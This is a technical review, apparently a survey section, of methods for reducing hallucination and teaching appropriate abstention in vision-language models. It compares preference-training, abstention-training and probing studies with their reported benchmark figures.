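Comparing images reduced hallucination on AMBER much more than ordinary DPO did. Each cell gives the share of answers that contain a hallucination, followed by the share of listed objects that the answers mention.

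| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | With image comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B (mDPO) | 64.9% / 75.6% | 58.9% / 74.1% | 37.7% / 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (mDPO) | 34.7% / 51.8% | 34.5% / 55.1% | 24.5% / 52.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (CHiP) | 48.6% / 61.0% | 38.9% / 61.0% | 24.5% / 57.8% |

Bunny hallucinated less partly because it said less, since it also mentioned fewer real objects. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less after training while mentioning slightly more real objects, so omission can't fully explain its improvement. It became more selective, but these figures can't show whether it perceived more of the image or only dropped its weakest guesses.

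In CHiP, the image comparison did less by itself. On Object HalBench, a test of invented objects in descriptions, ordinary DPO left hallucinations in 11.0% of answers. Adding only the image comparison reduced this to 9.8%, and adding only the word-level terms reduced it to 9.2%. Combining everything reduced it to 4.9%.

Wang and colleagues also broke down Bunny's scores by type of question, with 12 questions in each category. On questions about objects that weren't in the picture, the score rose from 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about attributes such as colour and shape, the score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 after ordinary DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. The model became much better at rejecting a false premise but showed no sign of getting better at describing finer details. Rejecting a false premise also differs from abstaining, because the image shows whether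 an object as large as a motorcycle has a rider.

The image comparison can discourage guessing about a number plate, but only if the degraded copy removes a detail that the model could see in the original. Suppose a model gives the right number 40% of the time with both a sharp and a blurred image. If training raises this to 60% with the sharp image and lowers it to 10% with the blurred one, the image term improves from 0.69 to 0.61 at $\beta = 0.1$. But the term doesn't specify what the model should say in the other 90% of its answers to the blurred image, so it might abstain or invent other numbers.

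If the plate is already unreadable in the better image, the term can make hallucination worse. Noise changes the whole picture, so a model could lower the loss by giving a number whenever the photograph looks clean overall. The anchor would reinforce this by keeping the number at least as likely as it was before training.

The choice of degraded copy matters a lot. Fu and colleagues got the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench with moderate noise (4.9%), followed by random crops (5.8%), rotated images (7.8%), black images (9.4%) and unrelated photographs (10.9%). They suggest the last two are too easy to tell from the original. Wang and colleagues also found that crops worked better than unrelated images. By the same logic, the best training pair for number plates might be two photographs that differ only in whether the plate is blurred, because the model couldn't tell them apart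 by their overall look.

### Corrected answers the model would not write

In many preference datasets, a person or stronger model has corrected the preferred answers. DPO struggles to teach such answers when the reference model would almost never give them. Yang and colleagues measured this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. After ordinary DPO, the model was hardly more likely to produce them than before.

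Their method, OPA-DPO, first makes these answers more familiar to the model:

1. The model answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the model's answer and a reference answer, and corrects any wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected and reference answers.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model for DPO, which prefers the corrected and reference answers to the originals. This stage also uses an image comparison and anchors like those in mDPO.

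Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. The AMBER results are again the share of answers that contain a hallucination, followed by the share of listed objects that the answers mention.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% / 51.6% | 31.8% / 51.9% |
| DPO without the fine-tuning step | 22.6% / 48.0% | 27.5% / 50.4% |
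| Fine-tuning step only | 23.2% / 52.8% | 21.4% / 54.1% |
| Both | 11.6% / 47.9% | 12.8% / 48.3% |

DPO reduced hallucination even without the fine-tuning step, although it barely made the corrected answers more likely. It probably worked mainly by making the original mistakes less likely. So if the corrected answer were "the plate is too small to read", DPO alone might suppress some wrong numbers without teaching the model to abstain.

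Adding the fine-tuning step halved the smaller model's hallucination rate with almost no change in coverage. This is good evidence that familiar preferred answers help for reasons other than making descriptions less complete. However, the DPO stage lowered both models' coverage by about five or six points compared with fine-tuning alone. Yang and colleagues call the result a "slightly conservative strategy" that avoids uncertain statements and may leave out ambiguous details.

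On the hardest set of POPE's yes-or-no questions, this caution raised the smaller model's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its overall accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. Since half of POPE's questions should get a "yes", these figures imply that the model wrongly confirmed about 3% of absent objects, down from 10%, but recognised only 68% of the objects that were present, down from 80%. POPE doesn't offer "I can't tell" as an answer, so a model that says "no" when it can't make out an object is wrong if the object is there.

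The fine-tuning step didn't do the same harm as overly detailed captions, even though GPT-4V could probably see details that LLaVA couldn't. This is perhaps because the training answers stayed close to what LLaVA could describe. GPT-4V made only small changes to LLaVA's own answers, and the reference answers came from a dataset in which a stronger model had chosen among answers written by the models in training. But if GPT-4V had replaced a wrong plate number with the right one, the fine-tuning step would have taught LLaVA to produce numbers it couldn't read.

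Yu and colleagues identify another problem with answers from outside the model. They consider a model whose most likely next word is a hallucination and analyse one training step on a correct word. They prove that the hallucinated word remains more likely than every correct word except the one used in training. That word can become more likely than the hallucination, so the proof doesn't show that such training must fail. It does suggest that training a model to call a plate "illegible" might not make it much more likely to say "too small to read", although real models generalize across words more than this analysis allows.

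Their solution is to train the model repeatedly on its own filtered answers. This reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and by an average of 79.5% on Object HalBench. Short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and a model can improve on Object HalBench by mentioning fewer objects, so neither result measures how much better the model used the images.

Even with suitable answers, DPO learns some comparisons much better than others. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) divided held-out comparisons into four groups by difficulty and tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B's progress on each group during training. The model learned to separate preferred from rejected answers well when they differed obviously, but lagged when the differences were subtle. Qiu and colleagues therefore adjusted the loss so that easy pairs have less influence.

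This could help with small but visible details, but it could make things worse for invisible ones. The method estimates difficulty by how clearly two existing vision-language models distinguish the answers. One of them is CLIP with 336-pixel input, the same kind of vision encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. If a plate is too small for that encoder, the method would treat two answers with different numbers as a very hard pair and give extra weight to a comparison from which the model can learn only to guess.

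### Preferences from degraded images

Some newer methods have the model write both answers, one from a better view of the image and one from a worse view. This removes the need for human raters, but the better view can have the same effect as a rater who sees more than the model. The outcome depends on which view the model receives when training rewards the better answer.

| Method | Source of preferred answer | Source of rejected answer | Image during DPO |
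|---|---|---|---|
| P²-DPO, first kind of pair | Original image plus a crop of the key region | Original with that region partly erased | Original, without the crop |
| P²-DPO, second kind of pair | Clean image | Noisy image | Noisy image |
| VisualDeltas | Full-size image | Copy with a tenth of the width and height | Full-size image |

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. They tested this on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, by measuring the ratio of average attention inside the area containing the answer to average attention outside it. The ratio averaged 14.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model correctly answered only 66.3% of the questions where it was above 14. Their training raised the average ratio to 18.7 and accuracy on such questions to 70.1%, compared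 with 65.7% accuracy after ordinary DPO.

These results show that attending to the right place isn't enough, but they don't show that the model had the evidence it needed. LLaVA can attend strongly to the patch with the number plate even if the characters are no longer legible in that patch. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from text below the model's perceptual resolution, and better processing can't fix those.

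The first kind of pair in P²-DPO has this problem with the distant plate. The crop could make the number readable, so the preferred answer might be "ABC 1234". DPO then rewards that answer when the model has only the original image. This is useful training if the features of the original image contain the number and the model hasn't been using it. If the features don't contain the number, the training teaches the model to produce one without evidence.

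With the second kind of pair, the model learns to give the clean-image answer when it receives the noisy image. That makes sense when the noise is light enough that a car or a large sign remains recognisable. But when the noise erases a number plate, the same training rewards guessing. If the model had answered "the plate is unreadable" for the noisy image, that sensible answer would be the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues filter out awkwardly worded answers and pairs whose probabilities differ too much or too little, but neither filter checks whether the detail survived the noise.

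This is nearly the reverse of the image comparison in CHiP, which makes a good answer less likely on a noisy image than on a clean one. P²-DPO also has a term that favours the preferred answer more when the crop is present than when the key region is partly erased, so different parts of its training can have opposing effects.

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, P²-DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7%. The rate was 34.5% for ordinary DPO and 27.3% for V-DPO, both trained on human corrections. In another table, the rate is 29.3% for the full P²-DPO and 33.6% without the noisy-image pairs, so those pairs seem to help with ordinary photographs too. But Zhang and colleagues report neither coverage nor answer length with these results, so the model may have hallucinated less partly because it said less.

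They also added noise to POPE's images. At one moderate noise level, the trained model scored more than 4 points higher than the original LLaVA, and it answered some questions correctly about images that people found hard to recognise. It may have perceived the objects despite the noise, or become better at guessing which objects usually appear in a scene. Yes-or-no questions can't distinguish these explanations, but questions about random plate numbers could, because scene knowledge doesn't help a model guess them.

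In *VisualDeltas* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026), the model answers each question twice, once from the full-size image and once from a copy with a hundredth of the pixels. DPO then trains the model to favour the first answer over the second, with only the full-size image as input. One version uses every pair, on the assumption that the full-size image led to the better answer. The other uses only questions that the model answered correctly from the full-size image and wrongly from the small copy. These made up 2,841 of 7,417 questions from HiTab, a collection of questions about complex tables.

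Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only those questions raised its accuracy on a different set of table questions, WikiTQ, from 66.4% to 69.9%. The gain was much larger, from 40.0% to 51.0%, when Huang and colleagues shrank the test images to a tenth of their width and height, even though DPO had used only full-size images as input. Supervised fine-tuning on correct HiTab answers raised accuracy on the shrunken images to 45.4%. The method changed accuracy very little on MathVision, whose simple diagrams remain usable at low resolution. This fits Huang and colleagues' view that the method improves the use of visual evidence rather than reasoning in general.

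Before training, the model tended to write more and be wrong more often when it received the small copy of an image. After training, its answers to full-size images became shorter and more accurate, so the gains didn't come from longer answers. The answers included the model's reasoning, so shortening them doesn't have the same drawback as leaving objects out of a caption.

The results on shrunken images are harder to interpret because the model may have become better at using the few details that remained, or better at guessing what a table probably contained. It still failed to give the right answer to 49% of the WikiTQ questions, and accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

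VisualDeltas could also discourage abstention. If the model says it can't read a table in the small copy, that response counts as the worse answer. This is fair during training, because the input is the full-size image and declining would usually be a false abstention. But training on full-size images also raised accuracy on small ones, so a reluctance to abstain could spread to them too.

The same data could instead teach both habits. For each question the model answers correctly only from the full-size image, one comparison could favour the correct answer when the model is given that image, and another could favour abstaining over giving the wrong answer when it is given the small copy. Some of those abstentions would be mistaken, because the small copy may still contain the detail.

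## Experiments that train models to abstain

Preference training against hallucination seldom includes an abstention among the answers it compares, so models have little chance to learn to abstain. Some researchers have instead added abstentions to the training data or rewarded them. This requires deciding which questions the model should decline, and most of the rules they use don't depend on what the model can perceive.

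### Questions that no photograph settles

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,334 images with 12,158 questions that a model should decline to answer. There are four kinds of question. For a photograph of elephants near water, one that depends on facts outside the picture asks why they are gathering there. One with a false premise asks how the elephants keep warm in the snowy tundra. A vague one asks for the color of "the thing behind them", and a subjective one asks whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. The 28 models they tested declined 21.3% of the questions on average.

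Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 other questions from this set. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and two related methods, ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training, and SimPO, which compares answers without a reference model. The table shows how many questions each model declined when the prompt contained nothing about declining.

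| Model | Before training | Supervised | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

Supervised training and ORPO both raise the probability of the example refusals directly, which probably explains why they had the largest effect. DPO's results are harder to explain. In theory, DPO should help most when the reference model already abstains fairly often. Qwen did start with the highest rate and gain the most, but InternVL3-8B hardly changed, even though it started at nearly twice the rate of the 2-billion-parameter InternVL model. DPO multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 15 for Qwen, 4 for the smaller InternVL model and 1.2 for the larger one.

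Zhu and colleagues got much stronger results from preference training on the same benchmark. DPO brought their three models to between 83% and 97%, and SimPO brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 99.6%, compared with 38.9% for Suresh and colleagues. Neither method is therefore inherently limited to the weak results Suresh and colleagues found, which more likely come from differences in data or training settings. In Zhu and colleagues' pairs, the preferred answer was an honest reply written by a stronger model, and the rejected answer was a dishonest reply from the models under test. Preference optimization can make a model abstain more when the preferred answers include abstentions.

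It is less clear whether these models learned to notice missing evidence, because some of their replies refuse and guess at once. For the distant number plate, such a reply might be "I can't read the plate, but it is ABC 1234". These mixed replies were most common in the smaller InternVL model after ORPO, at 33.2% of the total. After supervised training and with an added instruction to decline when evidence was lacking, the same model declined 99.7% of the questions by the main count. That count includes mixed replies, which were 30.8% of the total, so only about 69% were clean refusals.

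Training a model to abstain can also worsen the reasons it gives for refusing. Zhu and colleagues scored the explanations in each model's refusals from 1 to 10, with 3 or less meaning no explanation. Qwen's average fell from 6.99 to 3.10 after supervised training, but only to 6.20 after DPO. Yet Suresh and colleagues found that nearly every refusal from their supervised models cited missing evidence. Supervised training may have taught the models a stock phrase about evidence that often didn't fit the question, which would explain both results. Someone asking about an unreadable plate in a photograph needs the real reason, because it tells them whether a closer photograph would help.

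A high refusal rate on this benchmark partly reflects how often a model declines to give opinions. Subjective questions made up 305 of the 900 in the test, so a model can't refuse more than about 66% of the questions without refusing some subjective ones. Before training, the three models declined only 1 to 6% of the subjective questions, compared with 28 to 71% of the questions with false premises. Learning to decline subjective questions, such as those about the interconnectedness of living beings, is unlikely to help a model handle a blurred digit.

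Asking the models to refuse worked about as well as DPO for one model and better for another. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained models to decline if the image lacked enough evidence, refusals rose to 40.9% for the smaller InternVL model and 65% for the other two. A vaguer instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered", which didn't mention evidence, raised refusals by 18 to 41 percentage points. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen. The pictures and questions were identical each time, so these shifts can't come from better perception. Suresh and colleagues also pushed the untrained models' internal activations in a direction associated with refusal, which raised refusals by 1 to 15 points.

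The experiments hardly tested for false abstention. None of the trained models refused when asked to explain what was in each of 176 images, and accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, changed by about two points at most. Neither test includes questions about small details that a model can barely make out, so a model that had learned to refuse every question about fine print could pass both.

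Zhu and colleagues degraded some of their images, but only for models that hadn't been trained to abstain. Adding noise made five models decline to answer less often, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, while lowering the contrast had mixed effects. They suggest that a noisy image still contains enough recognisable patterns to make a model overconfident. But the questions were already unanswerable from the clean images, so the test doesn't show how a model reacts when noise removes the detail it needs.

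### Blank and mismatched images

Ahmed and colleagues kept the questions ordinary and changed the images. They theorize that normal training never shows a model what to do when the right image is missing, so they added such cases. They paired each of 3,000 training questions with four images: its own, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when given the right image and to decline otherwise.

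This second stage of training uses supervised fine-tuning, with equal weight on all four versions. The first stage trains only the connector, so that the features of the right image match the question better than those of wrong images. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question on 72.6% of blank or wrong images, up from 45.0%. That stage teaches a model to tell images apart, but not what to say when the right one is missing. The image comparison in mDPO has the same limitation.

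The two stages together reduced unsupported answers in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These rates are probably overestimates, because the AI judge counted more replies as unsupported than human annotators did.

The training also caused false abstention, where a model declines a question that came with its proper image. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, changing only the random seed, and the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. Runs with fewer unsupported answers had more false abstentions. One InternVL3-8B run reduced unsupported answers to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

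Much of the variation between runs seems to come from the model's threshold for abstaining, rather than from how well it separates good images from bad. Ahmed and colleagues could shift this threshold after training by changing the score of the first token of a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0%, while unsupported answers rose to 10.3%. When they matched two runs on false abstention, the difference in unsupported answers shrank from 8.1 points to at most 2.7. A developer who measures false abstention can therefore correct an overcautious model without retraining it.

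They retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different data to find out which examples mattered. The middle three columns give the share of unsupported answers for each kind of bad image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Proper images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
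| Proper and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Proper and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Proper images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Ordinary training on proper images made the model answer almost every question, including every one about a blank image. Captions that say too much are therefore only one cause of unwarranted answers. Accurate answers about visible things can also train away a model's existing tendency to abstain if the training data includes no examples of declining.

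The examples in the last row taught the model to refuse some questions about good images, but it still answered questions about 77.3% of the bad images as if the images were relevant. An older training set, whose questions mention objects missing from the image, did little better, at 73.9%. Learning to refuse certain kinds of question evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse when visual evidence is missing, so a model with a 90% refusal rate on MoHoBench might still invent a plate number.

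Similar-looking wrong images remained the hardest in every run. A model can recognise a blank image, or a street scene in place of an X-ray, without reading the question closely. With the wrong X-ray, it has to check whether the image shows the feature in question. In one example, the untrained Qwen was asked which bright white structures form an X and named the vertebrae, although the image showed no X. The most errors remained in chest X-rays, where images look most alike. Similarity can't fully explain the errors, because it predicted them less well within each subject area than across areas. Training on especially similar wrong images worked no better than training on images picked at random. People also found similar-looking wrong images difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

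An unreadable number plate should be harder still. The photograph shows the right car, with the plate where the question implies, and may differ from one with a readable plate in only a patch or two out of hundreds.

Some evidence suggests that the training helps with lost detail anyway. As Ahmed and colleagues gradually blurred the proper images, the refusal rate of the model trained on all four versions rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. With both training stages, the rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. The training set contained no deliberately blurred images, so the model had apparently learned something more general than spotting blank ones. But blur that makes a line of text unreadable can leave a large object recognizable, so an overall refusal rate doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions.

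### Characters that nobody can read

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the question in *Seeing is Believing?*, where they trained a model on damaged text itself. The 400 test cases in their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, require a model to extract information from identity cards, receipts and other documents in which software has blurred or covered some of the characters. The scoring sorts characters into three classes. The model should transcribe clear characters, flag partly hidden characters that a person can still recognise and include them in the answer, and leave blanks for unrecognisable ones.

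In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a completely covered "ti". The correct transcription is "Beau", a gap and "ful". The training is meant to make the model transcribe only what the image shows, even when any English speaker could fill the gap. A model that habitually fills gaps would also invent digits in an identity number.

The reward compares the model's output with the correct transcription:

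$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The model receives a similarity score for the clear characters, one for the unclear characters and one for the final answer, and the reward is their weighted sum.

Suppose one character of a seven-character plate number is completely covered. A final answer with a blank in that position has a similarity of 1. Putting any character there reduces the similarity to 6/7, or 0.86, even if the guess matches the real plate. This removes the usual incentive to guess.

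The incentive is reversed for a partly hidden character that the correct transcription includes, such as an 8. A blank or a wrong digit counts as one edit, while a correct guess counts as none. If the trained model can't distinguish the digit, its best policy is still to guess, as under ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The result therefore depends on who decides whether a character is recognisable.

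He and colleagues set that boundary by what a person could recognise. To check the labels, they cropped each damaged character out of the image and asked other models, including GPT and the largest Qwen2.5-VL, whether it was visible. The trained 7-billion-parameter model receives the full page, where the same character can be much harder to read. It may therefore be unable to perceive some of the characters that the reward requires it to read. If so, only the rater can see those characters, and the reward teaches the model to guess at them, even though the dataset was designed to discourage guessing.

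Training began with supervised learning on examples that include reasoning about each character, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward above. Scores are similarities multiplied by 100, not the percentage of documents the model read correctly.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
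| Trained model, supervised stage | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

Most of the advantage was there before reinforcement learning, which added about six points. It's hard to say how much the supervised stage added, because the smallest and largest Qwen models have identical starting scores in every column (21.53 on average), probably through a copying error. Training also covered the answer format, which the other models were given only in the prompt. The trained model read undamaged text about as well as before.

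The reward ablation is more informative about incentives. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the model scored 44.15 on unclear ones, about 13 points below the supervised model. Rewarding only the final answer gave 54.06, and the full reward gave 61.34. Training a model only on text it can read seems to damage its handling of text it can't, much as training on proper images made Ahmed and colleagues' model answer when shown blank ones. However, the score for unclear characters combines partly hidden characters, which the model should read, with covered ones, which it should leave blank, so a lower score could mean more guessing or worse reading.

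*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* also uses reinforcement learning on degraded documents, but its model hedges instead of abstaining. It transcribes everything and tags the parts it considers unreliable. This suits someone searching for a car, who can use a license plate reading with six certain characters and one doubtful one. It would be a poor choice for a pharmacy system that strips out the tags and acts on a guessed dose.

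### Rewards based on the model's own errors

A reward can also depend on how often the model itself gets a question right. The clearest examples so far involve text alone. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information and gives them a reward for declining of

$$r_{\text{decline}} = (1 - p^*) - P,$$

where $p^*$ is an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and $P$ is a penalty that changes during training to keep the model from collapsing into one kind of response. Leaving the penalty aside, a question that the model gets right one time in ten earns 0.9 for declining and about 0.1 on average for trying. At nine times in ten, the values swap. The estimate has a floor (0.05, for example), so that the model doesn't give up too early on hard questions it might learn to answer.

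*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead gives abstention zero points and fixes the penalty for errors. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold to 99%. The model has to learn by trial and error which questions meet the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

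The same idea would work for number plates. A developer could ask the model to read each plate ten times from the image it normally receives and count how often it fails. Yanuka and colleagues already measured errors this way to decide which details to remove from captions. The developer could then run DPO with the correct number as the preferred answer for plates the model can usually read, and an abstention for the rest.

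The choice of rule matters most in awkward cases. If a developer chose preferred answers by each rule in turn, they would come out as follows:

| Rule for abstaining | Plate that a person can read but the model can't | Lettering on a stop sign, blurred beyond recognition | Colour that is in the features but that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | The number | "Stop" | The colour |
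| Image doesn't match the question | The number | "Stop" | The colour |
| A person can't read it | The number | Blank | The colour |
| The model is usually wrong | Abstention | "Stop" | Abstention |

Only the model's own error rate gives the right target for the distant plate, but it has two weaknesses. First, it rewards any answer the model can easily guess from its language prior. That is harmless for a stop sign but dangerous for a medicine bottle with an unusual dose. Second, it trains the model to abstain on details it could learn to use. Veikherman and colleagues found so much unused evidence that this could affect many questions.

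Cropping would help separate the cases. If a model reads a plate reliably from a close crop but never from the full photograph, it can read well enough, and the detail was probably lost when the photograph was converted into the model's input. If it fails on the crop too, it may have a reading problem that more training can fix, or the file may not contain the number.

### Keeping the answers that were already right

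Abstention looks better when an evaluation ignores the correct answers lost to it. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) showed early on that this loss could be large. The best models of the time answered over 70% of the questions in a popular benchmark correctly, but they could answer fewer than 7.5% if errors were to stay at 1% and the models' own probabilities were used as confidence. The paper proposed a score that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

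Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, makes the loss of right answers an explicit limit. The method, ReFrain, solves

$$\max_g\ \text{correct abstentions}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\text{right answers lost}}{\text{answerable questions}} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the system with abstention added and $\varepsilon$ is the budget for losses. ReFrain leaves the answering model unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's scores for its first answer token to estimate whether the question is answerable, and below a cut-off the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang picks the highest cut-off that stays within the budget on a separate set of questions.

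The main tests use multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark, MM-UPD. Its unanswerable questions lack the correct option, offer only irrelevant options or come with the wrong image. All the methods below start from the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B model, which had already received supervised training on answering questions. That training had slightly lowered its rate of correct abstention, from 56.4% to 54.6%. Losses and corrections are out of 5,626 answerable questions.

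| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's classifier with its default cut-off | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

CLIP-UP retrains the model with an added signal about how well the image matches the text. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.37 points because the 41 errors the model corrected offset most of the 62 right answers it lost.

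Ordinary refusal training abstained correctly far more often than ReFrain at either budget, but it lost 2.5% of the answerable questions. For a medicine label, this might be an excellent trade-off. On a fresh set of diagrams that Zhang used once, after fixing all the settings, refusal training abstained correctly about five percentage points more often than ReFrain with the 0.5% budget. It lost four right answers and corrected five errors. ReFrain lost no right answers, but it can't correct errors because it can only withhold answers.

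A loss budget would address the main weakness in the MoHoBench experiments, but only if the answerable questions resemble those on which the model might wrongly abstain. For number plates, that means plates of various sizes that the model reads correctly, including many just above the smallest size it can read. A budget based on large, clear objects would not limit false abstentions on small text. The same applies to newer methods that retrain the answering model itself. Zhang lists several, including Reliable-V-RL; SAVOR, which adds calibration and abstention to the reinforcement learning reward; and *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan), which uses reinforcement learning to train separate confidence scores for seeing and for reasoning.

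### Asking instead of abstaining

A bare refusal leaves the user to work out what to do next. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter text model with a reward that checks whether it declines unanswerable questions and then identifies the missing information. This improved both abstention and clarification while largely preserving performance on answerable questions. For a photograph, the equivalent response would be that the plate is too small, followed by a request for a closer view.

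In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained vision-language models to ask clarifying questions. One part of their system decides whether to answer or ask, a second writes the clarifying question, and a third answers the original question once the user has replied. Their 266 ambiguous examples have clear images and clear questions, but the answer depends on a fact outside the picture. For instance, telling whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year can require knowing where it was taken.

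Supervised training teaches the first part when to ask, and reinforcement learning teaches the second what to ask. The reward favours short questions that target the missing fact, differ from the user's own question and resemble one that a person approved. It also adds 0.5 points if the reply changes the final answer, whether or not the new answer is right, and subtracts 0.3 if the answer stays the same. A follow-up question about an unreadable plate would therefore earn the bonus even if it only made the model replace one invented number with another.

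The system improved accuracy on two other collections of ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 8.3% to 34.5% on ClearVQA and from 22.5% to 37.5% on questions drawn from VizWiz. Part of the gain may come from the simulated user, GPT-4o, which could see the image and may have passed visual information to the weaker model.

Deciding when to ask for clarification proved difficult. On Cao and colleagues' own examples, training raised the share of ambiguous questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged from 38.1% to 83.3%, and 66% of the questions it flagged were ambiguous. On ClearVQA, its decisions were right only 53% of the time. Perfect decisions would have raised final accuracy on ClearVQA only from 34.5% to 41.8%, so the quality of its clarifying questions and its use of the replies also limited accuracy.

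The ClearVQA work had already used DPO to encourage models to ask a yes-or-no question when a visual question is ambiguous, so preference pairs can reward asking as well as abstaining. But asking "Is it ABC 1234?" about an unreadable license plate would be odd, since the user presumably wants the model to tell them the number. An open request for a better image is more useful, but neither the ambiguities in ClearVQA nor the missing facts in Cao and colleagues' examples call for one.

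## Whether the model can tell that it cannot see: internal signals and confidence rewards

A model can ask for a closer photograph at the right moments only if its internal state changes when a detail is missing. Two unreadable plates with different numbers produce the same features, but an unreadable plate and a sharp one produce different features, so a model could register that the characters are missing without encoding what they were. Several groups have looked for such a signal, and others have based training rewards on it.

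### What probes find

To train a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal state, researchers run the vision-language model on labelled examples, such as questions that the image does or doesn't settle, and record the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer. They leave the model unchanged and fit a formula such as

$$P(\text{answerable}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

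choosing the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that best match the labels. Then they test it on new examples. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Coin flips give 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high score means that the information is present in a simple form. It doesn't mean that the model uses it, and the probe may have picked up something else, such as wording that is common in unanswerable questions.

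Models easily detect when an entire image is blank. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes on nine models distinguished blank images from full ones with at least 99% accuracy, and for eight of the models they could do so from the first layer. So when a model invents an answer about a blank image, its activations still encode that the image is blank. Detecting that a plate is unreadable in an otherwise clear photograph is harder.

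*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) came closer to that case with 1,852 questions about ordinary, unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. Probes on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a macro-F1 of about 91%, a score that weights both classes equally. Yet when eight open models were asked to answer the questions directly, they abstained on an average of only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether a viewer could answer from the image, they answered no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 22.8% of the answerable ones.

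The signal is present even when the model isn't asked whether it can answer. In the smaller Qwen model, the direction that separated the two kinds of question during answerability judgments worked almost as well when the model was just answering (an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.92). He and Chen suspect that instruction tuning and preference optimization, which reward substantive answers, keep the signal from affecting the reply. They didn't test this by comparing models before and after preference training, which would be the most useful next experiment.

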